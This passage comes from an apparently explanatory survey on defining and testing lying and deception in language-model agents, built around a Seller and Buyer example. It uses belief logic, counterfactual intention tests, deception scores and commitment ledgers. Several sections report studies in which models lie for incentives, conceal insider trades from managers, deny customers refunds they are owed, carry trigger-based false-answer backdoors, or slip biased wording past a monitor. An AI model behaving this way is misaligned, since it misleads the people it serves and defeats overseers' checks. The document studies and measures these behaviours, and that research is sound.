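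Axiom K fails, because being 85% sure of σ and 85% sure that σ implies τ guarantees only 70% confidence in τ. Closure under logical consequence still holds for a single premise, because anything that follows from σ by logic alone is at least as probable as σ.

A threshold therefore only partly removes logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that an agent believes everything its beliefs imply. An agent with coherent credences still assigns probability 1 to every truth of logic and arithmetic. If such a Seller were certain of the 12 failures, the 400 units and the 2% limit, it would also have to be certain that the batch fails. A real model can get the division wrong, so the neutral question about the batch is still necessary.

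The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stricter definition of belief, which Dies and colleagues adapt, would restore the law that an agent who believes two statements also believes their conjunction. Under this definition, a belief's probability must stay above the threshold on the assumption of anything else that the agent doesn't disbelieve. Suppose an agent believes λ and σ in this sense, but not λ ∧ σ. Then it doesn't disbelieve that at least one of them is false, so λ and σ must each have a probability above 0.5 on that assumption. But their probabilities on that assumption add up to at most 1, because they can't both be true. This is a contradiction, so the agent must also believe λ ∧ σ.

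A drawback of Leitgeb's definition is that it excludes many ordinary beliefs. If we assume that the calibration claim and the packaging claim aren't both true, the probability of each falls from 85% to 46%, so the Seller believes neither in Leitgeb's sense. Dies and colleagues measured how close 12 open-weight models come to this standard, using probes to estimate the probabilities. In the typical model, the average belief about where a city is survived 88% of the assumptions tested, and the average belief about what a drug treats survived 71%. Strict stability requires 100%. These percentages depend on the probe and on how conditional probabilities are estimated, so they are better for comparing beliefs than for setting a pass mark.

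Dies and colleagues also found that at most 0.21% of the statement pairs they measured had exactly coherent probabilities, but the typical correction needed to make a pair coherent was small, at 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability depending on the subject. A checker can use the surviving laws as good approximations, except for credences close to the threshold.

### Whether liars know that they lie

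Two theorems of BIC logic depend on the axioms of self-knowledge. The theorem that liars believe they are lying needs axiom 4 (if you believe something, you believe that you do). The theorem that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs needs both axiom 4 and axiom 5 (if you lack a belief, you believe that you lack it).

Probability theory has no counterpart to axioms 4 and 5. A Seller could be 95% sure that the batch fails and only 10% sure that it believes this, without breaking any law of probability. It could even sincerely say "The batch fails, but I don't believe that it fails", since its credence in that whole sentence would be at least 85%. Sakama and colleagues prove that no agent in their logic can sincerely say this. The first theorem might fail even for an agent with good self-knowledge. If a liar were 85% sure of each of the three parts of its lie, and the parts were independent,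 it would be only 61% sure that it was lying.

We therefore need experiments to find out whether models know when they lie. In the most direct one, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (*Confidently Deceptive*, 2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct. The models gave deceptive answers low ratings, even when they saw the answers again in a fresh conversation without the original instructions. A deceptive answer got a lower rating than an honest one up to 99% of the time when the instructions had demanded a falsehood, and up to 89% of the time when they had not.

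This is good evidence that a model can often report that its deceptive answer is false. To believe that it lied, the model would also have to recognise its own intention. Asad and colleagues also found exceptions. They tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp, and some of these models rated their false answers as probably correct. The models may have been lying without knowing it, or they may not have disbelieved the answers, in which case they weren't lying.

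*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that research on introspection more generally has mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reviews studies in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of it, and in which models fine-tuned to take risks could describe themselves as risk-seeking. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that two well-known kinds of test don't require access to internal states. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from a manipulated input.

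This objection doesn't refute axiom 4, which requires only that the second belief exist, whatever its source. A Seller that rereads its own message and infers that it is lying satisfies the axiom. Accuracy is the bigger problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' reports about themselves are often wrong and sometimes made up. A model that relies on clues in the text will probably do worst when the text contains none, as with a bare "Yes, it passes." If the model denies that it lied, the denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know it lied, because the denial may be another lie.

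Models can also misunderstand questions about belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish believing something from knowing it and from its being true. Its leaderboard gives an accuracy of 80.7% for beliefs attributed to a third person but 54.4% for beliefs stated in the first person. Models had particular trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it was false. They also had a weak grasp of the rule that people can know only what is true. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that in the published version, which covered 24 models, the newest were over 90% accurate at telling true statements from false ones but still struggled with sentences that began "I believe that".

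These tests mostly concern other people's beliefs, so they don't show whether a model can identify its own. They do give testers a reason to avoid the word "believe" in questions, because a model may respond to "Do you believe the batch passes?" with a fact-check. Asking for a probability or a decision is safer. If the model fails to distinguish what the Buyer believes from what is true, that also casts some doubt on nested formulas such as B_a B_b σ, which half-truths require.

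### Contradictions and changes of context

Axiom D for communication rules out telling one hearer both σ and ¬σ, but real message logs can contain both. A checker that kept the axiom could derive anything from such a log, including that the Seller had lied about every subject it mentioned. It is better to record each statement as a separate event and drop axioms K and D for communication. If the Seller believes throughout that the batch fails, its "It passes" is a lie and its later "It fails" is sincere. Without these axioms, the theorem that a lie about σ implies that the speaker withholds ¬σ no longer holds, because the speaker may state ¬σ later.

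If the test report arrives between the two messages, both can be sincere, so the notation must specify the context of a belief as well as the agent who holds it. B_{a,c} σ means that agent *a* believes σ in context *c*, where *c* is everything the model can read at that moment.

The best evidence for adding this label is in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked three laws: the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own conversation, nearly every model broke each law in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for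 Gemma 4 31B. Some of this improvement may occur simply because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the later ones fit.

Models don't always give incoherent answers when questions are asked in separate conversations. Potash also asked every question separately, and the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. These models are newer than the ones Filbry and colleagues tested. Potash's prompts also contained all the relevant records, whereas a model asked about a future film's review score has to supply its own background. Questions about the Seller's batch are more like Potash's, because the report and the contract are in the context, while questions about the ten-year claim are more like the one about the film.

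None of the laws guarantees that the Seller's belief stays the same between its message and its neutral answer, so a tester who compares the two should state this assumption and check it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fit together as probabilities, so incoherence is not a sign of dishonesty.

The verdicts below are for beliefs within a single context, except in the last row.

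| Law in BIC logic | Verdict with a threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes both σ and ¬σ | Holds | The two credences would add up to more than 1 |
| A statement that the hearer is meant to believe is sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit | Holds | Follows from the first law and the definitions |
| Two lies, or a lie and a sincere statement, make a lying conjunction | Belief part holds | A conjunction is never more probable than its parts; intention needs a separate check |
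| Bullshit joined to a sincere statement is not sincere | Holds | The conjunction stays below the threshold |
| Two sincere statements make a sincere conjunction | Fails | 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72 |
| Two withheld facts make a withheld conjunction | Fails | The speaker may not believe the conjunction |
| Two half-truths with the same false conclusion combine with "or" | Fails | The proof joins two beliefs about the hearer |
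| Agents believe what follows from their beliefs | Holds for one premise, fails for several | Doubts about the premises add up; real models also make errors of logic and arithmetic |
| All of an agent's beliefs can be true together | Fails | Five can conflict at t = 0.8 |
| Liars believe that they are lying | Not guaranteed | Needs axiom 4 and the bridge axioms, and joins three beliefs; evidence on models is mixed |
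| Nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs | Not guaranteed | Needs axioms 4 and 5, which probability theory lacks |
| Nobody tells one hearer both σ and ¬σ | Fails | Message logs can contain both |
| An agent has a single set of beliefs | Fails across contexts | Answers from separate conversations often conflict |

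## Deciding whether a falsehood was meant to deceive

A tester can identify a knowing falsehood from a measured credence and a cut-off. To call it a lie, the tester also needs evidence that the Seller wants the Buyer to believe the statement, which is the intention condition I_a B_b σ in BIC logic. The tester can define intention by what the Seller would have done otherwise, infer it from how the Seller's falsehoods vary with incentives, or leave the condition out.

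### Why intention is harder to measure than belief

Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle in which any two help to predict the third. Most of an animal's desires concern feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, so biologists can usually guess what it wants and then work out what it believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs in the prompt to measure belief, but this doesn't help identify intention, because it settles in advance which payoff the Seller is pursuing.

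Asking the Seller about its motive is not much better. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open-weight models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, their answers ranged over all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, so no choice particular to one run could have existed beforehand. When the context did contain a secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. Once a model had named an option, it also produced reasons to fit. So if the Seller says afterwards that it was trying to close the sale, it may be making up that reason, unless its working notes from the time contain it.

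### What the speaker would have done otherwise

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) bases a definition of deception on counterfactual behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this definition to a small war game. The game is modelled as a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs whose arrows show what influences or informs what.

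In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one.

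The signaller does best by always defending, and the target by attacking only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller therefore passes for a strong one. The definition of deception has three parts:

1. Belief. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. The target spares a weak signaller that defends, as it would if it had seen strength, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. So it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.
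2. Intention. An agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome certain anyway, an alternative policy would have been at least as good. Always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average. The honest alternative, retreating when weak, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3. The signaller therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
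3. Deception. The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about the proposition, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that this account defines intention by behaviour rather than mental states, and that it excludes accidental misleading. Using this account, a tester can fill in a formula about mental states with behavioural evidence.

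The same treatment works less well for the speaker's belief. A signaller that always defends acts the same whether it is weak or strong, so by the first part of the definition it believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong, even though it can see which it is. The third part still counts the signaller as a deceiver, because that part only requires it not to believe the proposition. The definition therefore can't separate a lie from bullshit. A tester should keep the measured credence for the speaker's belief and borrow only the test of intention.

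Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) generalize that test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were certain anyway, but he would still light the fire if the loss of the car were certain anyway, so he intends the payout and not the damage to the car. When an agent has several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, the tester has to make the smallest sufficient set of outcomes certain together. For example, a Seller who lies both to make the sale and to avoid a penalty for shipping a bad batch may still lie if the tester makes only the sale certain.

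As a demonstration, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting when the user mentioned bananas unprompted, and kept hinting when the user mentioned apples. According to the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another of their examples, the test gave an implausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. These examples are single conversations with a 2023 model, so they only illustrate the method. But this one shows that a sentence added to make an outcome certain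 may change other things too.

### The test applied to the Seller

One way to test whether the Seller meant to deceive is to check whether it would still write "The batch meets the limit" if the Buyer's decision didn't depend on what it wrote. Suppose that a sale is worth 10 points to the Seller and telling the truth is worth 1. The Buyer accepts the batch 90% of the time if the Seller says it passes, and 20% of the time if the Seller admits that it fails. Lying earns 9 points on average and the truth earns 3. If the chance of a sale is 90% whatever the Seller writes, lying still earns 9 but the truth earns 10. A Seller that chooses by average points will then switch to the truth, which shows that it was lying to get the sale.

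Now suppose telling the truth is worth nothing to the Seller. With the sale fixed, both messages earn 9. The Seller still meets the definition of intention, because honesty would be just as good, but it has no reason to change its message, so the tester may see no difference. Ward and colleagues prove that observed changes in behaviour match the agent's intentions, but only for an agent that always finds the best policy and prefers the alternative when the two are equally good. A change in the Seller's message is therefore good evidence of intention, but the lack of a change is weaker evidence that there was none.

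Fixing the sale also tests the wrong outcome, strictly speaking, because the intention condition concerns the Buyer's belief. The tester should add a version in which the Buyer is already convinced that the batch passes and will never see the message. A version with an irrelevant change shows how much the answers move when the wording does. With invented figures for two Sellers, the number of runs out of 100 that contain the false sentence might look like this:

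| What the Seller's prompt says | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80 | 80 |
| The sale is final and the message only goes on file | 15 | 76 |
| The Buyer is already convinced and will not see the message | 17 | 78 |
| The Buyer has moved to a new office | 79 | 81 |

Seller A was lying. Seller B may be repeating a habit, or may not care whether it tells the truth. Because of cases like the C-4 translation, the tester should also ask the neutral question about the batch under each version of the prompt. If Seller A's credence that the batch passes was high under the original prompt and low under the others, the change in its message would reflect a change in belief and would not be evidence of intent to deceive.

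### Strategic and reflexive falsehoods

The contrast between the two Sellers resembles one that biologists draw between animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a reflex. They call deception strategic when the agent acts because of the effect on someone else's beliefs.

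Smith and colleagues discuss an example close to the work that agents do, in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. The monitor did not catch this, but Smith and colleagues think the model probably picked up a habit of harsh wording rather than planned to hide anything.

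Falsehoods that follow incentives are some evidence of strategy, provided that the tester also checks how often the model gives false answers that don't benefit it. In an experiment by Shkolnikov, a trading agent that has used an inside tip keeps its gains by denying it, while an agent that never used a tip gains nothing by confessing to one. A model that gives false answers equally often in both cases is just unreliable. The matching check for the Seller is to give it a good batch and measure how often it says that the batch fails.

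Random sampling can also produce a falsehood to which the model assigned a lower probability than the truth. Shkolnikov asked models questions about an equipment log and measured the probabilities of their answers before sampling. When the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled answers was false. A tester should use the model's output probabilities if they are available, and otherwise needs many runs.

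The most direct recent evidence about intention comes from changing what the hearer knows. Shkolnikov told the trading agent either that its manager already knew about the tip or that the manager knew only what the agent's report said, and kept the payoff neutral. Averaged across question wordings, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4 26B, and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6 27B, when the manager didn't know. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. An agent might also avoid lying to an informed manager because the manager would catch it, so a version with an already convinced hearer is a cleaner test.

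The same experiments give a reason to be careful with stated goals. When the prompt told the trading agent to maximise quarterly returns, concealment rose by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen if hiding the tip protected the gains. It also rose by 3 and 4 points, respectively, if hiding the tip forfeited them, although an agent that was really pursuing returns should have become more open in that case. The comparison was exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs, but it suggests that a profit-seeking role somewhat increases concealment whether or not concealment protects the gains.

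*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a larger test that separates incentives from instructions. Customer-service agents handle 112 cases, including one in which a customer is entitled to a refund to their card but the company would rather keep the money. The agent first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the benchmark scores only the cases where the agent answers correctly. The agent then talks to a simulated customer with a business incentive that never mentions lying, with an explicit instruction to deny the claim, or with neither.

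With a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive alone and 88% under the instruction to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% and 86%, respectively, and GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition. Lies told under the incentive alone are better evidence about the agent's own intention, because an instruction to lie is enough to explain the falsehood.

A model can follow an incentive without wanting to mislead anyone. In the games studied in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models often broke public promises when doing so raised their payoff, but most of them didn't recognise that they were breaking a promise. They responded to the payoff and apparently ignored what the other players believed. A tester who varies only the Seller's commission could mistake this behaviour for deceit, so the tester also needs to vary what the Buyer believes.

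The intention may also belong to the operator. Shkolnikov tested the trading agent with two prompts. Both gave it a goal and circumstances that favoured concealment, and one also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive goal that originates in a model. That is a reasonable conclusion about the origin of the goals, but a Seller can pursue a goal that someone else gave it. If the Seller's prompt contains the misleading script, the prompt is the first thing to correct.

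### Checking only for knowing falsehoods

The remaining option is to measure the Seller's belief and compare it with the message, without measuring intention. Smith and colleagues say this makes examples easier to produce and still catches a strategic deceiver that says something false. It would miss a half-truth such as "388 of 400 units passed", but they also suggest asking follow-up questions and checking whether the answers are false. For example, the tester can ask whether the batch meets the limit. An honest answer reveals what the Seller left out, and a dishonest one is a knowing falsehood. This catches some half-truths, but only if the tester knows what to ask.

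A count of knowing falsehoods doesn't show developers which are reflexive and which are strategic, and this matters mainly because the two need different remedies. Developers can measure a reflexive falsehood and train it away because it appears whenever its trigger does. A strategic one may disappear during the test, because the Seller infers that it has nothing to gain there, and then return when a real Buyer is reading. The difference matters much less to a Buyer who only wants to know whether to rely on the message.

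### A lie as a change in the hearer's beliefs

Dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how messages change beliefs, models lying by its effect on the hearer. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), van Ditmarsch sets intention aside and models a lie as an update, an operation that changes what agents believe. Before the lie, the speaker believes the statement is false. After a successful lie, the hearer believes it and the speaker still doesn't.

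For the Seller's first sentence, two possible worlds are enough. In one the batch passes, and the Seller, having read the report, believes that it passes. In the other, which is the actual world, the batch fails and the Seller believes that it fails. The update then works as follows:

1. Before the message, the Buyer considers both worlds possible.
2. On hearing "The batch meets the limit", the Buyer discards every world in which the Seller doesn't believe this. Only the world where the batch passes is left.
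3. The Seller's own beliefs stay as they were.

The Buyer now believes that the batch passes and that the Seller was sincere. A lie, an honest statement and bullshit would all have changed the Buyer's beliefs in the same way, because they differ only in what the speaker believed beforehand. So nobody can tell from the Buyer's beliefs alone whether the Seller lied.

The case is harder when the Buyer has already inspected the batch and believes that it fails. Van Ditmarsch gives separate logics for three kinds of hearer. A credulous Buyer rules out the only world it still considered possible and ends up believing everything, including contradictions. A sceptical Buyer ignores the message. A revising Buyer replaces its earlier belief with the new one and stays consistent.

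### Measuring whether the lie worked

To see which of these a language-model Buyer resembles, a tester can copy its context before and after the message and ask each copy how likely it is that the batch meets the limit. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned a similar comparison into a score that they call belief misalignment. If the speaker sends n messages about several facts, the score is

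(1/n) · (Σ |truth − credence after| − Σ |truth − credence before|)

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the sums run over the facts. A positive score means that the listener has moved away from the truth. In simulated dialogues, including one between a house seller and a buyer, this score had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive a dialogue was, compared with 0.61 for the share of false statements. The ratings came from 20 people and covered 60 dialogues.

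The score can miss a lie that comes with true information. Suppose the Buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 in both "the batch meets the limit" and "388 of 400 units passed". The Seller asserts both, though only the second is true. The Buyer doesn't check the figure against the contract and moves to 0.9 and 0.95. The Buyer's total distance from the truth falls from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The resulting score of −0.025 suggests that the Seller was slightly informative, but the Buyer is now badly wrong about the one fact that decides the purchase. A tester should therefore calculate the change for each fact separately. An honest mistake would produce the same score as a lie, so the score measures how far the Buyer was misled but not whether the Seller was honest.

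Deception also requires the message to have caused the false belief. Sakama and colleagues sketch a definition of deception by lying as

LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ

where the double arrow means that *b*'s belief is a consequence of the lie. They include lies that keep an existing belief alive, which a comparison of before and after would miss. A Buyer that trusts the Seller's brand might start at 0.90 and move only to 0.92 after the lie. If another copy of the same Buyer drops to 0.03 when the Seller tells the truth, the lie made a difference of 0.89. A tester should therefore compare the Buyer that heard the lie with one that heard the truth.

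The formula doesn't require σ to be false, so Sartre's prisoner, whose lie happened to be true, would count as a deceiver. Adding the condition ¬σ fixes this. The definition that Sahbane and colleagues use already requires a false belief.

A statement can be a lie even if it deceives no one, and this distinction makes a large difference to the numbers. Among the 11 models that lied most often under the incentive in KnownLieBench, the share of cases with a lie stayed near 38% whether the simulated customer's initial trust was low, medium or high. The agents could only guess the trust level from the conversation, so this doesn't show that they would ignore it if they knew it. But the share of lies that succeeded, which mostly meant that the customer missed the lie and didn't get what they were owed, rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. A tester who counted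 only successful deception would rate the same Seller as about three times as dishonest with a trusting Buyer as with a wary one.

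## Specifying honesty as public commitments

Estimating what the Seller believes requires access to the Seller's model, and testing what it intended requires many reruns, so a Buyer from another company can do neither. The Buyer has only the messages, a clock and what arrives on Friday. A commitment-based definition of honesty can work from this evidence because it treats each message as creating obligations that anyone can record and later check.

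### Singh's case against private meanings

The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued for this approach in the late 1990s, when the main agent languages defined messages by the speaker's beliefs and intentions. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) considers open systems such as online markets, where agents from different makers serve different interests. In these systems, someone has to be able to determine whether an agent is using the language correctly. Definitions based on mental states don't allow this, since nobody can check a belief from outside. Singh adds that even knowing how an agent is built doesn't settle which beliefs it has. Researchers' trouble with probes suggests that this is still largely true.

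Singh also objects that communication is public, whereas beliefs and intentions are private. Raising your hand at an auction counts as a bid, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to your card, whatever you believed or intended.

Sincerity still has a place in this account. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh holds that every message makes three claims that a hearer can challenge, and turns each of them into a commitment. For two of the Seller's sentences they are:

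| Claim | "The batch meets the limit" | "I will send the full report by Friday 17:00" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The batch meets the limit | The Seller will send the report by then |
| Sincerity | The Seller believes that it does | The Seller intends to send it |
| Justification | The Seller has reason to know this | The Seller is able to do what it promises |

The Seller owes truth and sincerity to the Buyer, and justification to the group in which they deal, such as a marketplace.

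Anyone can test the commitment to truth by checking the facts. Testing sincerity requires finding out what the Seller believes, and Singh concludes that nobody can do this reliably in an open system. But the Seller is still committed to being sincere, so a tester with access to the model can use neutral questions or a probe to gather evidence that the Seller broke this commitment. A knowing falsehood is then one of several kinds of violation.

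### The parts of a commitment and its life cycle

Fornara and Colombetti turned the idea into a data structure that a program can update, and left mental states out of it. For the promise to send the report, the main fields are:

- debtor: the Seller
- creditor: the Buyer
- condition: none
- content: the Seller sends the full report
- time interval: from now until Friday 17:00
- state: active

The content also has a mode, which specifies whether it must be true throughout the interval or only at some moment in it. Delivering the report once before the deadline fulfils the promise to send it. "These units will last ten years" must stay true for the whole ten years, so one early failure violates it.

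A commitment can be in any of these states:

- Conditional: the debtor owes nothing yet. "If you pay by Wednesday, I will ship on Thursday" starts out like this, and it lapses if Wednesday passes without a payment.
- Active: the condition has come true, or there never was one.
- Fulfilled: the content has become true.
- Violated: the content has become false, for example because the deadline has passed.
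- Released: the creditor has given up its claim. Fornara and Colombetti call this "cancelled", and in their system only the creditor can cancel.

Later versions also let the debtor cancel a commitment. In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses, cancelling while the commitment is conditional merely ends it, but cancelling after the condition has come true is a violation. For example, the Seller can withdraw its shipping offer without violating the commitment only until the Buyer pays.

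Fornara and Colombetti's other main addition is the precommitment, which a request creates because an agent normally can't create a commitment for someone else. The other agent may accept the precommitment, reject it or let it expire. They treat a question as a request for an assertion, which gives the Buyer a defence against half-truths. "388 of 400 units passed" commits the Seller only to the figure, but if the Buyer asks "Does the batch meet the limit?", the Seller has to commit itself to an answer or visibly avoid giving one. The basic rules don't penalise avoidance, because an unanswered question just expires, so a system meant to penalise silence needs an additional duty to answer.

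In this system, informing and promising have the same definition, as Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) separates commitments that something is true from commitments to make something happen. A stock quote, for example, can be a claim about the price or an offer to sell at that price.

In Singh's logic, an agent committed to each of two claims is also committed to their conjunction. This law failed for belief with a threshold. A Seller that is 85% sure of each claim may not believe the conjunction, but once it has asserted both claims, it is answerable for the conjunction. The law needs extra assumptions for promises, because an agent can keep two promises at different times without their contents ever being true together.

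Singh also proposes that nobody can be committed to a claim and its negation under the same condition. This rule is too strict for real message logs. Fornara and Colombetti's structure allows a Seller to have one entry for "the batch passes" and another for "the batch fails", so an observer knows that one is false before finding out which.

### How an assertion creates a duty to give grounds

A commitment to a claim's truth is a weak protection on its own, because the facts may come out late or never. Work on argument and assertion also describes a duty that takes effect as soon as someone questions the claim.

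Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, one of Singh's sources, gives each participant in a dialogue a commitment store, the set of statements that the participant has accepted. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, and retracting the statement removes it. The store resembles a belief base, but it records moves in the conversation and need not match what the speaker thinks.

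In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) divides the commitment that an assertion creates into two components. One is accountability, meaning that others may criticise or sanction the speaker if the statement is false. Charles Sanders Peirce had compared this to signing a contract. The other is discursive responsibility, meaning that the speaker must show that the statement is true or take it back when someone legitimately challenges it. The speaker can also answer a challenge by pointing to a source whose word they relied on.

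Philosophers disagree about what counts as a challenge. Marsili reports that Robert Brandom counts only an incompatible assertion, such as "No, the batch failed". Marsili also accepts questions such as "How do you know?" and "Is that true?". The broader rule is better for software agents because a Buyer usually has no evidence of its own to contradict the Seller. Marsili calls a challenge redundant if the conversation has already settled the matter, so a Buyer can't create new duties by repeating a question after seeing the proof.

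Guesses create weaker duties than assertions. If the Seller writes "I guess the batch meets the limit", the Buyer can ask why it thinks so, but the Seller may fairly reply that it doesn't know whether the guess is true. A ledger should therefore record whether an entry comes from an assertion or a guess.

Philosophers who define lying by commitment use commitment to decide which statements can be lies, but they still require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A coding agent that enters "all tests passed" in a form has committed itself to that statement, so on this view it can lie without wanting to deceive anyone.

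Viebahn's *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021) uses commitment to separate lying from misleading. Pepp's *What Is the Commitment in Lying* (2022) describes this commitment as a responsibility to justify one's knowledge of what one has communicated, tested by whether the speaker could consistently dismiss a challenge to do so. Suppose the Seller says "388 of 400 units passed" and the Buyer asks how it knows that the batch meets the limit. The Seller can answer that it never said that, so by this test its sentence was misleading but not a lie. Pepp argues that the test doesn't adequately explain the commitment. *Saying, Commitment, and the Lying–Misleading Distinction* (2023) also finds serious flaws in it and proposes a simpler account that keeps insights of the traditional view, on which liars say, rather than imply, what they believe to be false.

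Ordinary speakers are less forgiving of implied falsehoods. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2022), in *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment*, gave 400 people 14 short stories in which a speaker implies something they believe is false. In ten of the stories, participants judged the implication to be a lie. Their ratings closely followed how committed they thought the speaker was to the implied content. This supports the idea that judgements of lying follow commitment, but it also means a ledger of literal statements will omit commitments that many people would hold the Seller to. Asking the Seller directly about the implied content is probably the most reliable way to get those commitments into the ledger.

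### A ledger for the claim and the promise

Suppose the Seller sends only "The batch meets the limit" and "I will send the full report by Friday 17:00", at 09:00 on Monday. (If it also sent "388 of 400 units passed", anyone with the contract could see at once that the claim was false.) The two sides have agreed that a challenged speaker has 24 hours to respond. The ledger opens with three entries, in each of which the Seller is the debtor and the Buyer is the creditor:

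- Truth: the batch meets the limit.
- Grounds: if the Buyer challenges the claim, the Seller gives grounds for it or retracts it within 24 hours.
- Report: the Seller sends the full report by Friday 17:00.

| Time | Event | Truth | Grounds | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The Seller sends both sentences | active | conditional | active |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The Buyer asks, "How do you know that the batch meets the limit?" | active | active, due Wednesday 10:00 | active |
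| Wednesday 10:00 | The Seller has not answered | active | violated | active |
| Friday 16:40 | The full report arrives and shows 12 failures in 400 | violated | violated | fulfilled |

The observer who keeps this record needs the messages, the contract and a clock. As Singh points out, the observer can be the Buyer itself. The observer finds a violation by Wednesday, more than two days before the Buyer learns of the failures. "Active" in the truth column means only that nobody has settled the question yet. On Friday the Seller keeps its promise, which reveals that its claim was false.

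Some steps in monitoring a commitment require more than checking the time. *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2010) distinguishes noticing that a deadline has passed from recognising that an event counts as the promised action, for example that a bank transfer counts as a payment. If a one-page summary arrived at 16:40, the observer would need a rule for deciding whether it counted as "the full report".

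The Seller could have answered the challenge at 09:30 on Wednesday with "388 of 400 units passed". The sentence is true, but combined with the contract it shows that the batch fails, so it isn't grounds for the claim. The observer could immediately mark the truth entry as violated. A half-truth is therefore much less useful to a Seller that has to offer it as a justification.

A retraction at 09:30 would have fulfilled the grounds entry. What happens to the truth entry depends on the rules chosen. In a commitment store, retraction removes the statement, but under Fornara and Colombetti's rules the Seller can't cancel its own commitment. A specification should probably let a retraction end the duty to defend the claim but keep the original entry and its outcome, because a Buyer who paid on Tuesday relied on the claim while it stood. The Buyer could have written on Thursday that it no longer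 wanted the report. The report entry would then have become released, and nothing the Seller did on Friday could have violated it.

The observer can reach all these verdicts without knowing whether the Seller lied, misread the contract or has beliefs at all.

The duty to give grounds also works against bullshit. A truth entry for "These units will last ten years" might stay open for a decade, but the Buyer can ask today how the Seller knows. The Seller has no data, so it must retract the claim, miss the deadline for giving grounds, or invent them. Invented grounds, such as a laboratory test that never took place, are new claims with entries of their own, and the Buyer can check them long before the ten years are up.

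### Lies without violations and violations without lies

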